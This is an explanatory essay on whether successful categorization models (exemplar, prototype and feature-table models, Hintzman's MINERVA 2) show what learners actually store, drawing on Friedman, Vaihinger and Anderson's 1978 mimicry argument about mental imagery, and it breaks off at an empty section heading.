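# Does behaving as if something were stored show that it is stored? Exemplars, prototypes and lookup tables in minds and neural networks

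## What it means to say that people behave as if they stored something

Categorization is sorting things into kinds, as when someone recognises an animal as a dog or a rash as measles. Psychologists study it largely by teaching people unfamiliar kinds, and they write mathematical models to predict which kind a person will choose. Most of these models describe something the learner has kept: every example she saw, an average of the examples, or a list of weighted features. Many of the models predict very well, but people disagree about whether that success justifies saying that the examples, the average or the list are in the learner's head. The same question has come up with artificial neural networks, which people also know first by their outputs.

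In a typical experiment, a person sees one unfamiliar shape at a time on a screen, guesses whether it belongs to category A or category B, and learns whether the guess was right. There are nine shapes, which differ in four features, such as form, size, colour and border. Each feature has two possible values, which the experimenter codes as 1 or 0.

| Shape | Form | Size | Colour | Border | Category |
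|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| A3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A |
| A4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| A5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho report in *Categorization and Concepts* that at least 30 studies have used exactly this arrangement, with materials ranging from geometric forms to yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships. Four two-valued features allow sixteen shapes, and the experimenter can also test the learner on the seven she has never seen.

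The generalized context model is the standard exemplar model, an exemplar being a stored record of one particular item met before. It compares a test shape with each of the nine training shapes, adds up the similarities for each category, and turns the two sums into a probability of answering "A". Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, call exemplar theory the most prominent cognitive theory of categorization for more than 30 years and credit it with good fits to a wide range of data. In one test from 1991, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who devised the model, taught people to sort cartoon faces into two arbitrary groups. He then showed them a larger set and asked which group each face belonged to and whether they had seen it in training. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated (0.36), yet the same model accounted for 96 per cent of the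 variation from face to face in the first set and 92 per cent in the second.

One possible conclusion is that the people had stored the faces in memory and consulted them. The theory is usually worded in a way that suggests this. *The generalized context model* (2012), for example, states in its chapter summary that "people represent categories by storing individual exemplars in memory". Asking the people would not help much, because, as Ashby and Rosedahl point out, exemplar theorists are careful to assume that nobody is aware of consulting these records.

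### Representations, fits and free parameters

An internal representation is a state inside a person or a machine that stands for something and affects behaviour because of what it stands for. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, compares mental representations to words on a page or data packets in a fibre-optic cable, because they are physical things that carry content and one can cause the next. Saying that a learner represents shape A1 is therefore a claim about her brain, not just a description of her choices. A representation's content is distinct from its format. For example, a traveller can remember the way to the station as a map or as a list of turns, and will usually walk the same streets either way.

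A representation predicts behaviour only when combined with a process that uses it. Suppose someone glimpses a shadowy animal and must decide whether it was a cat or a fox. Goldstone and colleagues observe that a full description of her cat and fox representations would still leave her answer open, because she might wait until the evidence for one animal passes a threshold, or she might compare the evidence for both and choose the animal with more. They conclude that researchers should speak of a representation-process pair, meaning a stored format together with the operations that use it, and that results which seem to favour a format nearly always do so only given a particular process. An experiment therefore tests the format and the process together.

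Models also contain free parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and the researcher sets using the data. The generalized context model has an attention weight for each feature, a parameter for how sharply similarity falls as the differences between two items grow, and one for any general bias towards answering "A". For the shapes above, that makes five free parameters, because the four attention weights must sum to one and so only three are free. The strength of each stored example is usually fixed in advance, at the relative frequency with which the learner saw it paired with its label.

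To fit the model, the researcher takes the proportion of "A" answers that people gave to each of the sixteen shapes and uses a computer to search for the values of the five parameters that bring the model's proportions closest to the observed ones. A good fit therefore means that some parameter values reproduce the choices, not that the researcher had predicted them. The more parameters a model has, the more patterns of choice it could have matched, including patterns nobody produced, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. A stricter test is to set the parameters using one set of data and then predict another without adjusting them.

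The names of the parameters can also mislead. A best-fitting weight of 0.4 on colour is first of all the value that makes the model best match the learner's responses. Saying that she gave 40 per cent of her attention to colour is a further claim.

### Useful fictions and a billiard player

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933) built a philosophical system on the habit of describing things "as if", and published it in 1911 as *The Philosophy of "As If"*. *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s* (2021) dates the writing of the book's main part to the autumn and winter of 1876 and treats Vaihinger as a philosopher of modelling decades ahead of his time.

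Hans Vaihinger's central distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hans Vaihinger*, is between hypotheses and fictions. Someone who proposes a hypothesis thinks it may be true and hopes evidence will confirm it, while someone who uses a fiction regards A as if it were B, knowing that it is not. For example, physicists who calculate the pull between the sun and the earth treat both as points, though neither is one, and get a nearly correct answer because the sizes they ignore make so little difference. Vaihinger drew two lessons that bear directly on stored exemplars: an idea's usefulness is no argument for its truth, and people tend to forget which of their ideas are fictions and begin to treat them as hypotheses about the world. He thought this had happened with atoms, but atoms turned out to exist, so what looks like a convenient fiction can turn out to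 be real.

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used the phrase "as if" to defend economic theory against critics who complained that businessmen do not calculate marginal cost and marginal revenue as the textbooks suppose. He gave the example of an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he shoots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could judge the angles exactly by eye and could do the calculations instantly. Nobody believes that he does any of this. The predictions succeed because a player who could not somehow arrive at much the same shots would not be an expert. Asked for his method, the player may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck; Friedman counted neither as evidence for or against the hypothesis. He made the same point about the leaves on a tree, which are arranged as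 if each had sought the most sunlight, although leaves seek nothing and just grow better where the light falls.

Vaihinger and Friedman mean slightly different things by "as if". Vaihinger's fiction is false, and its user knows it. Friedman takes no position on whether the player knows the formulas, because it makes no difference for his purposes. An as-if model of categorization is of Friedman's kind. Its author uses it to predict choices and takes no position on what is in the learner's head. A realist adds the claim that the structure in the model exists in the learner and helps to cause her choices.

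Friedman's defence is good for someone who wants to predict prices or billiard shots, but by his own argument it does not help someone who wants to know about memory. He held that what counts as an assumption depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and that a hypothesis that succeeds for one purpose may fail for another. A psychologist of memory is trying to find out whether the learner has kept the examples, so she cannot treat that claim as an assumption whose truth doesn't matter as long as the predictions are accurate.

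Researchers do not always make clear which reading they intend. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) find it surprising that behavioural economists, who set out to make economics more realistic about people, rely on as-if arguments as heavily as the economists they criticise, and use them to justify "psychological" models with extra parameters. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, moving from a model that fits to a claim about what people store.

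### Three claims

A modeller who reports success with the shapes might be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The model predicts the learner's choices.
2. The learner carries the information that the model uses.
3. The learner holds that information in the format the model describes, and retrieves it when she chooses.

The first is a claim about behaviour, which data can settle. The third is the full realist reading. The second is easy to overlook, but an example shows how it differs from the third. Goldstone and colleagues imagine four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. A prototype is a stored summary of a category, in one version the average, which here is 4 inches. Suppose a learner has stored only the four separate lengths. Her memory contains the information that the average is 4, because it follows from the lengths, but the number 4 is not itself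 stored. A prototype model would then be right about her in the second sense and wrong in the third. If another learner has stored only the average, she cannot recover the individual lengths, so an exemplar model would be wrong about her in both senses, even if it predicted many of her choices.

Before training the learner could only guess at the nine shapes, and afterwards she labels them correctly, so she must have retained something about which shapes belong in which category. This is a modest version of the second claim, but the exemplar model requires more. If a shape scores two points when its form is 1, one when its size is 1, two when its colour is 1 and one when its border is 1, every shape in category A scores at least four and every shape in category B at most three. A learner who had kept only this list of weighted features, called a feature table, and a cut-off between three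 and four would label all nine shapes perfectly without a record of any of them. A perfect score in training would not distinguish her from a learner who had stored the shapes, though her answers to the seven new shapes might, as might asking her which shapes she had seen before.

### From prediction to storage

Researchers who pass from a successful model to a claim about memory seldom write the argument out. In full it has three premises and a conclusion:

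1. A model that posits structure S predicts behaviour B.
2. The subject shows behaviour B.
3. No serious rival model without S predicts B as well.
4. So the subject has S.

The first premise requires that S contribute to the predictions. Suppose we added to the generalized context model the assumption that each learner keeps a mental diary of the session but never consults it. The enlarged model would predict exactly as well as before, and nobody would take this as evidence of diaries. A structure also yields predictions only together with a process, so successful predictions support the two jointly. A researcher could be wrong about both and still predict correctly.

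In the second premise, B is often an average across participants rather than an observation of one person. In Nosofsky's 1991 comparison, for example, each data point pools all the participants' answers for one face. When people respond differently, their average can resemble a model that describes none of them, so "the subject" in the conclusion may not correspond to any actual participant.

Without the third premise, the argument is a well-known fallacy, affirming the consequent. If a lamp's fuse has blown, the lamp is dark. But we cannot conclude from a dark lamp that the fuse has blown, because the bulb may be dead. Similarly, "if she has stored the exemplars, she will choose like this" and "she chooses like this" do not imply "she has stored the exemplars".

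The third premise makes the argument an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Scientists constantly rely on such inferences and can properly use one for memory, though it doesn't amount to proof. Its strength depends on how hard people have looked for rivals and how much worse those rivals explain the evidence. In the 1991 study, Nosofsky also fitted a prototype model, which accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in category answers and 87 per cent in recognition, compared with 96 and 92 per cent for the exemplar model. The exemplar model therefore had a real but narrow advantage over one rival, which doesn't show that it would beat models nobody had yet built.

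The third premise can seem secure for a long time, as it did in astronomy. For some thirteen centuries the best account of the planets was Ptolemy's, in which each planet circles a point that itself circles the earth. It predicted the position of Mars to within about one degree. Copernicus's system was hardly more accurate, but it showed that Ptolemy's circles were not the only way to predict the planets' positions so well.

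In a 1968 categorization study, Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on patterns of nine dots, each a random distortion of an underlying pattern that the learners never saw during training. In a later test, people classified the original pattern better than they classified new distortions of it. Posner and Keele took this to suggest that learners extract a prototype and use it, which was a reasonable inference when there was no rival explanation. Exemplar theorists later proposed that learners could produce such results without a prototype, by storing the distortions and judging how similar they are to the pattern being classified.

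The premise is easier to defend for the second of the three claims than for the third. Almost any serious model of the shape experiment will have the learner carry some information about which shapes belong where, but rivals that do without a particular format are much easier to find. Ashby and Rosedahl's 2017 model, for example, works by changing the strength of connections between brain cells and never retrieves an exemplar, yet under suitable assumptions it makes the same predictions as the generalized context model, the most successful exemplar model. If it counts as a serious rival, the third premise is false for the generalized context model, and fitting the same choices more closely would not change that.

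## What exemplar, prototype and feature-table models say is stored

A rival model threatens the inference from behavior to storage only if it posits something different, so we need to specify what the learner stores in each model and how she uses it. In the example used throughout, a learner studies six items that vary on three features, each with the value 1 or 0. Category A contains 111, 110 and 011, and category B contains 000, 001 and 100. She then sees a new item, 101, and has to choose its category.

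### A record of each item

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed the context model, which the generalized context model directly extends. In their model, the learner stores a record of each studied item and its category. A test item acts as a retrieval cue, and the learner is more likely to retrieve a record the more it resembles the test item.

Each feature has a mismatch value between 0 and 1. Where two items agree on a feature they score 1, and where they differ they score the mismatch value. Their overall similarity is the product of these scores. If every mismatch value is 0.2, the new item 101 compares with the six records like this:

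| Stored item | Category | Where 101 differs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | A | second feature | 0.2 |
| 110 | A | second and third | 0.04 |
| 011 | A | first and second | 0.04 |
| 000 | B | first and third | 0.04 |
| 001 | B | first | 0.2 |
| 100 | B | third | 0.2 |

The probability of answering A is the summed similarity to the A records divided by the summed similarity to all the records. That is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.44), or about 39 per cent, so the learner will usually call 101 a B.

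Because the scores are multiplied, one close match counts for more than several middling ones. A record that differs from the test item on one feature and another that differs on three together contribute 0.208. Two records that each differ on two features contribute only 0.08, although each pair has four differences in total. Medin and Schaffer thought this suited everyday concepts. A mannequin resembles a person in many respects, but people don't count it as one, because a single difference (it is not alive) can bring the product close to zero.

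Medin and Schaffer claim less about memory than the label "exemplar theory" suggests. The stored records may be incomplete. Someone who spent training testing whether red things belong in A, for example, may have kept little about shape or size. Medin and Schaffer also allow that people have general knowledge about a category, and say only that it plays no independent part in these judgements. A realist reading of their model is therefore a claim about what the learner consults, so finding a prototype elsewhere in her memory would not refute it.

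They also leave part of the process open. The learner might weigh all six records together, or she might recall one record, with a chance proportional to its similarity to 101, and repeat its label. The chance that the recalled record is an A is again 0.28/0.72, so her choices would look the same either way.

It is also unclear what counts as one record. In the chapter *Theories* of *The Big Book of Concepts* (2002), Gregory Murphy asks whether a neighbour's bulldog, met a hundred times, counts as one exemplar or a hundred. When Nosofsky trained people on patches of colour and showed one patch five times as often as the rest, they rated that patch and similar ones as more typical of the category, and his model did better if it counted each presentation separately. In our example, if the learner saw 001 five times as often as the other items and stored every encounter, the B total for 101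 rises from 0.44 to 1.24, and the chance of an A answer falls from 39 to 18 per cent.

### Attention and distance

Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 keeps the stored records and takes the mismatch value apart. It treats items as points in a space with one dimension per feature. The distance between a test item x and a stored item y is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + w₃|x₃ − y₃|

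where the attention weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and the number c sets how steeply:

s(x, y) = e^(−c · d(x, y))

The choice rule is the one above, with a bias b for each category:

P(A) = b(A)·S(A) / [b(A)·S(A) + b(B)·S(B)]

Here S(A) is the test item's summed similarity to the stored A items, and S(B) its summed similarity to the stored B items.

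When similarity decays exponentially with distance, each extra unit of distance multiplies similarity by the same factor, so adding the distances on each feature has the same effect as multiplying the similarities. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that this reproduces Medin and Schaffer's multiplicative rule. In the example, weights of one third each and a c of about 4.83 produce a mismatch value of 0.2 on every feature and, without bias, 39 per cent for 101. For two-valued features, the models differ only in notation and the bias term. Nosofsky's version is more useful when features vary by degree, as brightness does, because two items can then differ a little or a lot.

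The attention weights also greatly widen the range of behaviour the model can fit. Suppose the learner notices that the second feature alone separates the categories and attends only to that feature. Its mismatch value drops to 0.008, the other two rise to 1, and the chance of an A answer to 101 falls below 1 per cent. She would behave as if she followed a one-feature rule while still consulting six records. Nosofsky and Johansen use such changes in attention, together with changes in sensitivity, to reinterpret many results that had led other researchers to propose separate systems for rules or prototypes. Covering many findings with one mechanism counts in the model's favour, but the same flexibility makes a good fit to any one finding weaker evidence for stored exemplars.

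As *Theories* notes, a mismatch value near 1 could mean that the learner ignored the feature or saw its two values as very similar. Researchers can't tell which from her choices alone, but they can ask other people to rate how similar the values look.

### A summary of each category

In a prototype model, the learner keeps one summary per category. For two-valued features, the natural summary is the most common value of each feature, which gives 111 for A and 000 for B. Averaging works better for sizes than for colours. Medin and Schaffer remark that people who have seen red and blue examples do not act as if they had seen purple ones.

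For a fair comparison, the prototype model here uses the same multiplication and choice rule as the exemplar model. The new item 101 differs from 111 on one feature, for a similarity of 0.2, and from 000 on two, for a similarity of 0.04. The chance of an A answer is therefore 0.2/0.24, or about 83 per cent. The exemplar model gave 39 per cent, so a single item seems enough to tell the models apart.

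It is not enough once the mismatch values are free. A researcher who had observed 39 per cent could suppose that the second feature matters more to this learner than the others, and set the prototype model's mismatch values at 0.5, 7/44 (about 0.16) and 0.5. The similarity of 101 to 111 is then 7/44 and its similarity to 000 is 0.25, or 11/44. The chance of an A answer becomes 7/18, which is exactly the exemplar model's figure. But the new values also change the predictions for the other items:

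| Item | Exemplar model | Prototype model, all mismatch values 0.2 | Prototype model, adjusted to fit 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 94% | 99% | 96% |
| 110 or 011 | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| 010 | 61% | 17% | 61% |
| 101 | 39% | 83% | 39% |
| 001 or 100 | 17% | 17% | 14% |
| 000 | 6% | 1% | 4% |

For 111, the adjusted model predicts 96 per cent and the exemplar model predicts 94 per cent. An experimenter would need hundreds of answers to detect the difference.

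If the mismatch values are instead set to about 0.56, 0.2 and 0.56, the prototype model agrees with the exemplar model on all eight possible items. This is possible because these categories are unusually regular. The second feature separates them perfectly, and every B item is the mirror image of an A item. With less regular categories, adjusting the free parameters can often make the two models agree on the items used for fitting while they still differ on others.

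### A weight for each feature

So far, a prototype has meant one ideal member of a category. According to Murphy's chapter, few psychologists hold this view of natural categories, since no single bird could stand for penguins, hummingbirds and turkeys. Eleanor Rosch, whose work in the 1970s inspired prototype theory, denied that this was what she meant. Researchers more often treat the prototype as a weighted list of features. Someone's list for dogs might give "short hair" a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one, although no dog could have all three. To classify an animal, the person adds the weights of the features it has, subtracts for those that do not fit, and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

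For the two-valued features in our example, the ideal member and the weighted list come to the same thing. An item's similarity to 111 is the product of the mismatch values of the features on which it has a 0, and its similarity to 000 is the product of the mismatch values of those on which it has a 1. The odds of an A answer are the first product divided by the second. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so

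log odds of A = ±w₁ ± w₂ ± w₃

with a plus sign where the item has a 1 and a minus sign where it has a 0. Each weight w is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that feature's mismatch value (these are not the attention weights above). The mismatch values 0.5, 7/44 and 0.5 become weights of 0.69, 1.84 and 0.69. For 101 the sum is 0.69 − 1.84 + 0.69, or about −0.45, which means odds of 7 to 11 and a probability of 39 per cent. For 111 it is about 3.22, which means odds of 25 to 1 and a probability of 96 per cent.

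This is a feature table. A learner who had stored two ideal members and how much each feature matters would answer every item the same way as a learner who had stored three numbers and no ideal member, so choice data on these items could not tell the two learners apart.

Medin and Schaffer reached an additive formula of the same kind and found that several other models reduce to it. In one, people store how often each feature value occurs in each category. In another, they store every item, work out the test item's average distance from each category's members, and choose the nearer category. In our example, 101 differs from the A items on 1, 2 and 2 features, an average of 5/3, and from the B items on 2, 1 and 1, an average of 4/3, so it goes into B. A table with weights of 1/3, 1 and 1/3 gives the same margin, because 1/3 − 1 + 1/3 is −1/3. So storing exemplars is not enough to make a learner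 behave differently from one with a feature table. The context model can behave differently because it also multiplies across features before it adds across exemplars.

Multiplication makes the model sensitive to combinations of features. If items have just two features, and 11 and 00 belong to category A while 10 and 01 belong to category B, each value occurs equally often in both categories. The category averages are therefore identical, and no set of separate weights will sort the four items correctly. An exemplar model with mismatch values of 0.2 still classifies 11 correctly 72 per cent of the time (1.04/1.44). A defender of feature tables can add combinations to the list, so that "first and second alike" becomes a feature with its own weight. That works for small examples, but Murphy calculates in his chapter that someone who knows 25 things about bears would also need 300 pairs and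 2,300 triplets. Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments on the contrast between combining features and adding them, and the results favoured the context model.

In 1974, Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips used feature lists to predict how long people take to judge whether sentences such as "A finch is a bird" are true. According to their feature-comparison model, memory holds a list of features for each word. The features for "bird" range from defining ones, which anything must have to be a bird, to merely characteristic ones, such as flying. The reader first compares the full lists for the two nouns. She answers yes at once if they overlap a great deal, and no at once if they hardly overlap. If the overlap is middling, she goes on to a slower check of the defining features alone. "An ostrich is a bird" therefore takes longer to judge than "A finch is a bird".

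Suppose the second feature is the defining one in our example. On this model, the learner notices that 101 shares two of three features with the typical A, hesitates, checks the second feature and answers B. The one-stage prototype model with equal mismatch values would predict A. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012), in *Concepts and Categories*, say that theories of this family made "minimal commitments" about how memory organises concepts. Rival theories at the time specified an organisation, a network in which the path from "canary" to "animal" runs through "bird" and longer paths take longer to travel.

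### A prototype that appears only at retrieval

The prototype models described so far store a summary of the category, while the exemplar models use no summary. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, described a third kind of model, in which the learner stores only individual experiences but produces a prototype when she needs one.

In Hintzman's computer simulation, MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own trace, even if it repeats an earlier one. A trace is a row of numbers, with +1 or −1 for each feature and 0 where information is missing. The program compares a cue with all the traces at once and calculates how similar each one is. It then cubes the similarities so that close matches dominate. For example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.512 and 0.008. Finally, it multiplies each trace by its cubed similarity and adds up the results feature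 by feature. Hintzman called this sum the echo.

Suppose our learner's traces include the category names, and somebody says "A". The three A traces match this cue equally well, and the B traces contribute nothing if the two names are unrelated. If we code each feature as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the A traces 111, 110 and 011 add up to +1, +3 and +1 on the three features, apart from a common scaling factor. The signs of these sums give 111, the prototype of A, and their sizes show how consistent each feature is within the category.

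The example shows how the mechanism works, but not that it can produce something new, because 111 was itself a training item. Hintzman's simulations show that it can. He generated random prototypes of 13 features, made each exemplar by reversing the signs of four features, and stored only the exemplars. When he used the category name as the cue, the echo's average correlation with the unstored prototype was 0.62 for categories of three exemplars, 0.73 for six and 0.79 for nine. In one fairly typical case, the echo had the wrong sign on only one feature, compared with four for every stored exemplar. A learner who stored only exemplars could therefore call the prototype to mind.

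The simulation also reproduced a result that psychologists had taken as evidence of a separate, more durable memory of the prototype. Over days or weeks, people get worse at classifying the training items, but their accuracy on the prototype declines less. MINERVA 2 simulates forgetting by erasing features at random from all the traces. Accuracy on a training item depends heavily on that item's own trace, so it falls as the trace decays. The prototype moderately resembles many traces, so features lost from some can still be present in others. Medin and Schaffer had already offered a similar explanation, in which forgetting makes the records harder to tell apart.

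Hintzman had more trouble with a 1981 finding by Renée Elio and John Anderson that people classify an item better when the two relevant training examples also resemble each other. They argued that exemplar theories could not explain this. The first echo in MINERVA 2 supported their argument, with 70.9 per cent correct when the examples were alike and 68.2 when they were not, a difference small enough to be chance. Hintzman then fed the echo back in as a new cue, and by the third echo the figures were 72.1 and 57.0. Only the process had changed, not the stored traces, so the original result counted against one pairing of representation and process, not against exemplar storage itself.

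Hintzman argued that the experiments he considered could be explained without stored abstractions. He did not deny that people store abstractions, since on his theory reflecting on an echo is another experience and leaves its own trace. Jones (2018) describes a small but growing group of models that extend Hintzman's idea to word meaning. They store only episodes, and the general meaning of a word emerges when a person retrieves them.

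### How much the exemplar model explains

The models above mostly predict how people sort items into categories, but people use concepts for much more than that. Murphy (2016), in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, accepts that exemplars matter in some categorization judgements and in category-learning experiments, but concludes that there is no exemplar theory of human concepts "in a broad sense". He argues that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for several important phenomena, and for some of them he finds it difficult to see how one could be adequate.

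He had raised related doubts in his 2002 book, *The Big Book of Concepts*. According to Metapsychology's review, he thought exemplar theory was less able to explain how infants learn concepts, how people draw inferences from categories, and why some levels of category are more basic than others (people more readily call something a dog than a mammal or a spaniel). He also doubted that experiments with contrived categories reveal much about ordinary ones, which have many more members and a richer structure, and are easier to learn.

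Combined concepts illustrate the difficulty clearly. Rips and colleagues give the example of a "trout flashlight", which a listener might take to be a flashlight used when catching trout. She has never seen one, so she has no records of trout flashlights to consult. An exemplar theorist can say that she consults her records of trout and of flashlights, but the formulas above don't specify how to combine them.

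Exemplar theorists have responded by extending their models beyond the geometric shapes used in laboratory experiments. *A Formal Psychological Model of Classification Applied to Natural-Science Category Learning* acknowledges that little work had tested such models on real-world categories. It describes rocks on eight dimensions and uses these descriptions to try to predict how people learn geologists' rock categories. Nosofsky, Ehinger and Osth (2025), in *Tests of a hybrid-similarity exemplar model of context-dependent memorability*, apply the approach to recognition memory for pictures of rocks, allowing some items extra weight for a highly distinctive feature.

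This fairly answers the complaint about artificial materials, but the tasks with rocks still involve only sorting and recognising. The models of word meaning that Jones describes come closer to answering the question of scope. Murphy's objection does not refute the narrower claim, because a geology student could well use stored examples to tell granite from gneiss, however she understands "trout flashlight".

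## Why different stored structures can predict the same behaviour

The prototype model matched the exemplar model on all eight items because the categories were unusually regular. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that models can match without such regularity. For a wide range of models, a theorist can replace the stored format with a very different one and adjust the processes to compensate, leaving every prediction about behaviour unchanged. When models with different internal structures predict the same behaviour, this is called mimicry. Anderson was writing about mental pictures, but his argument also applies to categories.

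### Pictures or descriptions

If you ask people how many windows their home has, many will say they pictured the rooms and counted. Both sides in the dispute accepted that people have this experience, but they disagreed about the format of the information behind it. Imagery theorists such as Allan Paivio, Roger Shepard and Stephen Kosslyn thought it was spatial, something like a picture. Others, including Anderson and Zenon Pylyshyn, thought it consisted of propositions. A proposition is an abstract statement, built by fixed rules, that can be true or false. "The knight attacks the king" and "the king is attacked by the knight" express the same proposition.

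Imagery theorists found that when people judge whether one object is a rotated copy of another, they take longer the further it has been rotated, often by a constant amount per degree. We would expect this if they were turning a picture in their heads. Kosslyn also found that people took longer to confirm a detail of an imagined object when he asked them to imagine it small, as if the detail were hard to make out.

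Anderson (1978) answered in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that a theorist could explain each result with either pictures or propositions. For example, people may call up fewer propositions about an object when they imagine it small. Kosslyn and his colleague James Pomerantz thought this explanation was ad hoc, invented just to fit the result. But the picture theory also has to assume that mental pictures have a fixed grain too coarse for small details, and the idea of a picture doesn't require that.

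### How to build a mimic

Anderson divides a model's work into three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response R. In the simplest case each happens once:

R = D(T(E(S)))

Now suppose a rival model uses another format, and a rule f translates every representation in the old format into a counterpart in the new one. The reverse rule, f⁻¹, translates it back. We can then give the rival these processes:

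E′ = f E

T′ = f T f⁻¹

D′ = D f⁻¹

The operations run from right to left. T′ therefore translates a representation into the old format, transforms it as the original model would, and translates the result into the new format. If we put the three processes together, each f⁻¹ cancels an f:

D′T′E′(S) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D T E(S)

The two models give the same response to every stimulus. They also pass through corresponding states, so the rival can reproduce response times if each of its steps takes as long as the matching step in the original. Anderson admitted that the rival's machinery may have to run faster to do this, because it may also have to perform translations. Knowledge of the brain could rule out that extra speed, but he thought nobody knew enough about the brain to do so.

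The construction works only if there is a definite procedure for translating back and, more importantly, the rival's encoding preserves every distinction that the original's does. The first requirement is light, because Anderson finds it hard to imagine the brain computing anything that would violate it. The second is needed because if the original treats two stimuli differently and the rival stores them identically, no later process can recover the difference.

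The four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches have an average tail length of 4 inches. A learner who stores only that average would store the same number after seeing four lizards with 4-inch tails. A learner who stores each length can calculate the average and so mimic the first learner, but the first learner cannot in general mimic the second. Two formats can each mimic the other only when they preserve the same distinctions, as Anderson thought pictures and complete propositional descriptions did.

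### Turning a letter

Anderson's worked example comes from an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard. People saw a letter, usually tilted, and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture model, the person holds the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, for filled and empty squares. She turns the grid by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored upright grid.

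In the propositional model, she holds a description. Her description of an R lists six line segments with their shapes, lengths and end points, and the angles between the straight ones. It also gives the letter's axis and the angles that locate the letter's main points relative to that axis.

| | Picture model | Propositional model |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Grid of filled and empty squares | List of statements about lines and angles |
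| One step of turning | Move the whole pattern round slightly | Change the values for orientation slightly |
| Decision | Compare filled squares with the stored grid | Compare lines and angles with the stored description |

If each step covers ten degrees, both models take six steps for a letter at 60 degrees and twelve for one at 120 degrees, so both predict that response time rises with the angle.

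The formula for T′ guarantees that some suitable process exists, but the steps it describes need not be the simplest. Read literally, it has the person draw a grid from her description, turn the grid, and then describe the result. If she did this, the propositional model would contain a picture and would just be the picture theory under another name. But Anderson points out that these steps change only the orientation values, which the person can change directly without a grid.

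Changing the angle in small steps may still seem arbitrary in a propositional model. Kosslyn and Pomerantz argued that a half turn should be especially easy with propositions, because the person could just swap left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that small steps are equally arbitrary in the picture model. In a computer simulation like Kosslyn's, turning a grid by 180 degrees takes no more computation than turning it by one degree. Both sides added gradual turning to fit the response times, so neither can call the other's model ad hoc for doing so.

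Anderson accepts that parsimony, the preference for theories that assume less, would count against a mimic if the detour were the simplest way to run it. His theorem therefore does not make all mimics equally good, and a theorist has to look for a shortcut in each case.

### What can still decide between formats

Anderson claimed that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the format of mental images is pictorial or propositional, but he did not conclude that behavioural experiments are useless. Many models make false predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model that makes the same predictions. He thought that no model in 1978 came close to explaining the known results on imagery, so finding one that did would be a substantial achievement even if other models could explain them equally well.

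Anderson looked to other kinds of evidence. If people process visual and verbal information according to different laws, a theory with a single code for both will need more and more special assumptions. Anderson and Rebecca Paulson found that memories for faces and for verbal descriptions interfere with each other and follow similar principles of interference, which favours a single code. Work by Cooper favoured two codes, because it suggested that people match complex shapes as quickly as simple ones, whereas more complex verbal material slows them down. Such evidence might show that people have two codes, but Anderson doubted that it could show what either code is like.

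He thought efficiency was one reason to expect several formats. A programming language he knew had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for spatial information and strings for sequences. Programmers could put everything in lists, but their programs would run much more slowly. He thought evolution would favour similar specialisation in people.

It is harder to say which format is efficient for a given task. Kosslyn and Pomerantz argued that a map is better than a chart of distances for telling whether three cities lie on a straight line. Anderson replied that a person with the chart can check whether two of the distances add up to the third. Which method is quicker depends on the device that carries it out.

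Physiology could settle the matter in principle, because someone might find a grid of activity in the brain that corresponds to the picture. In 1978 the main evidence was that the right half of the brain does better on spatial tasks and the left on verbal ones. Anderson thought this was weak evidence about format, since the two halves might use different procedures on the same kind of propositions.

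### Where the critics pressed

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He attributed five mistaken beliefs to Anderson:

- Behavioural data cannot distinguish rival models.
- An invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories.
- Propositional models deserve equal credibility if they can account for the data that support image models.
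- Propositional descriptions make parsimonious models.
- Image models cannot support research until someone specifies them explicitly.

Several of these only partly fit what Anderson wrote. He said that behaviour can refute many models, and that his proof does not show which of two models is simpler. He complained that imagery theorists had not said precisely what an image is, but he also built a picture model to show that the usual objections to picture theories fail.

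The point about invertible functions is more serious, because psychologists often compare models that discard different information, and the theorem does not guarantee that such models can mimic each other. Hayes-Roth held that a difference in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. This is true when one learner has kept only the average length and another has kept every length, but it need not be true of pictures and descriptions that preserve the same distinctions.

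The complaint about equal credibility also has some force, because a theorist who predicts a result before anyone has observed it deserves more credit than one who adjusts his model afterwards. Anderson agreed, but argued that the credit belongs to the format and process together. He thought imagery theorists had seldom derived their results from the format, and had just felt that pictures implied them.

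### The same answers or the same steps

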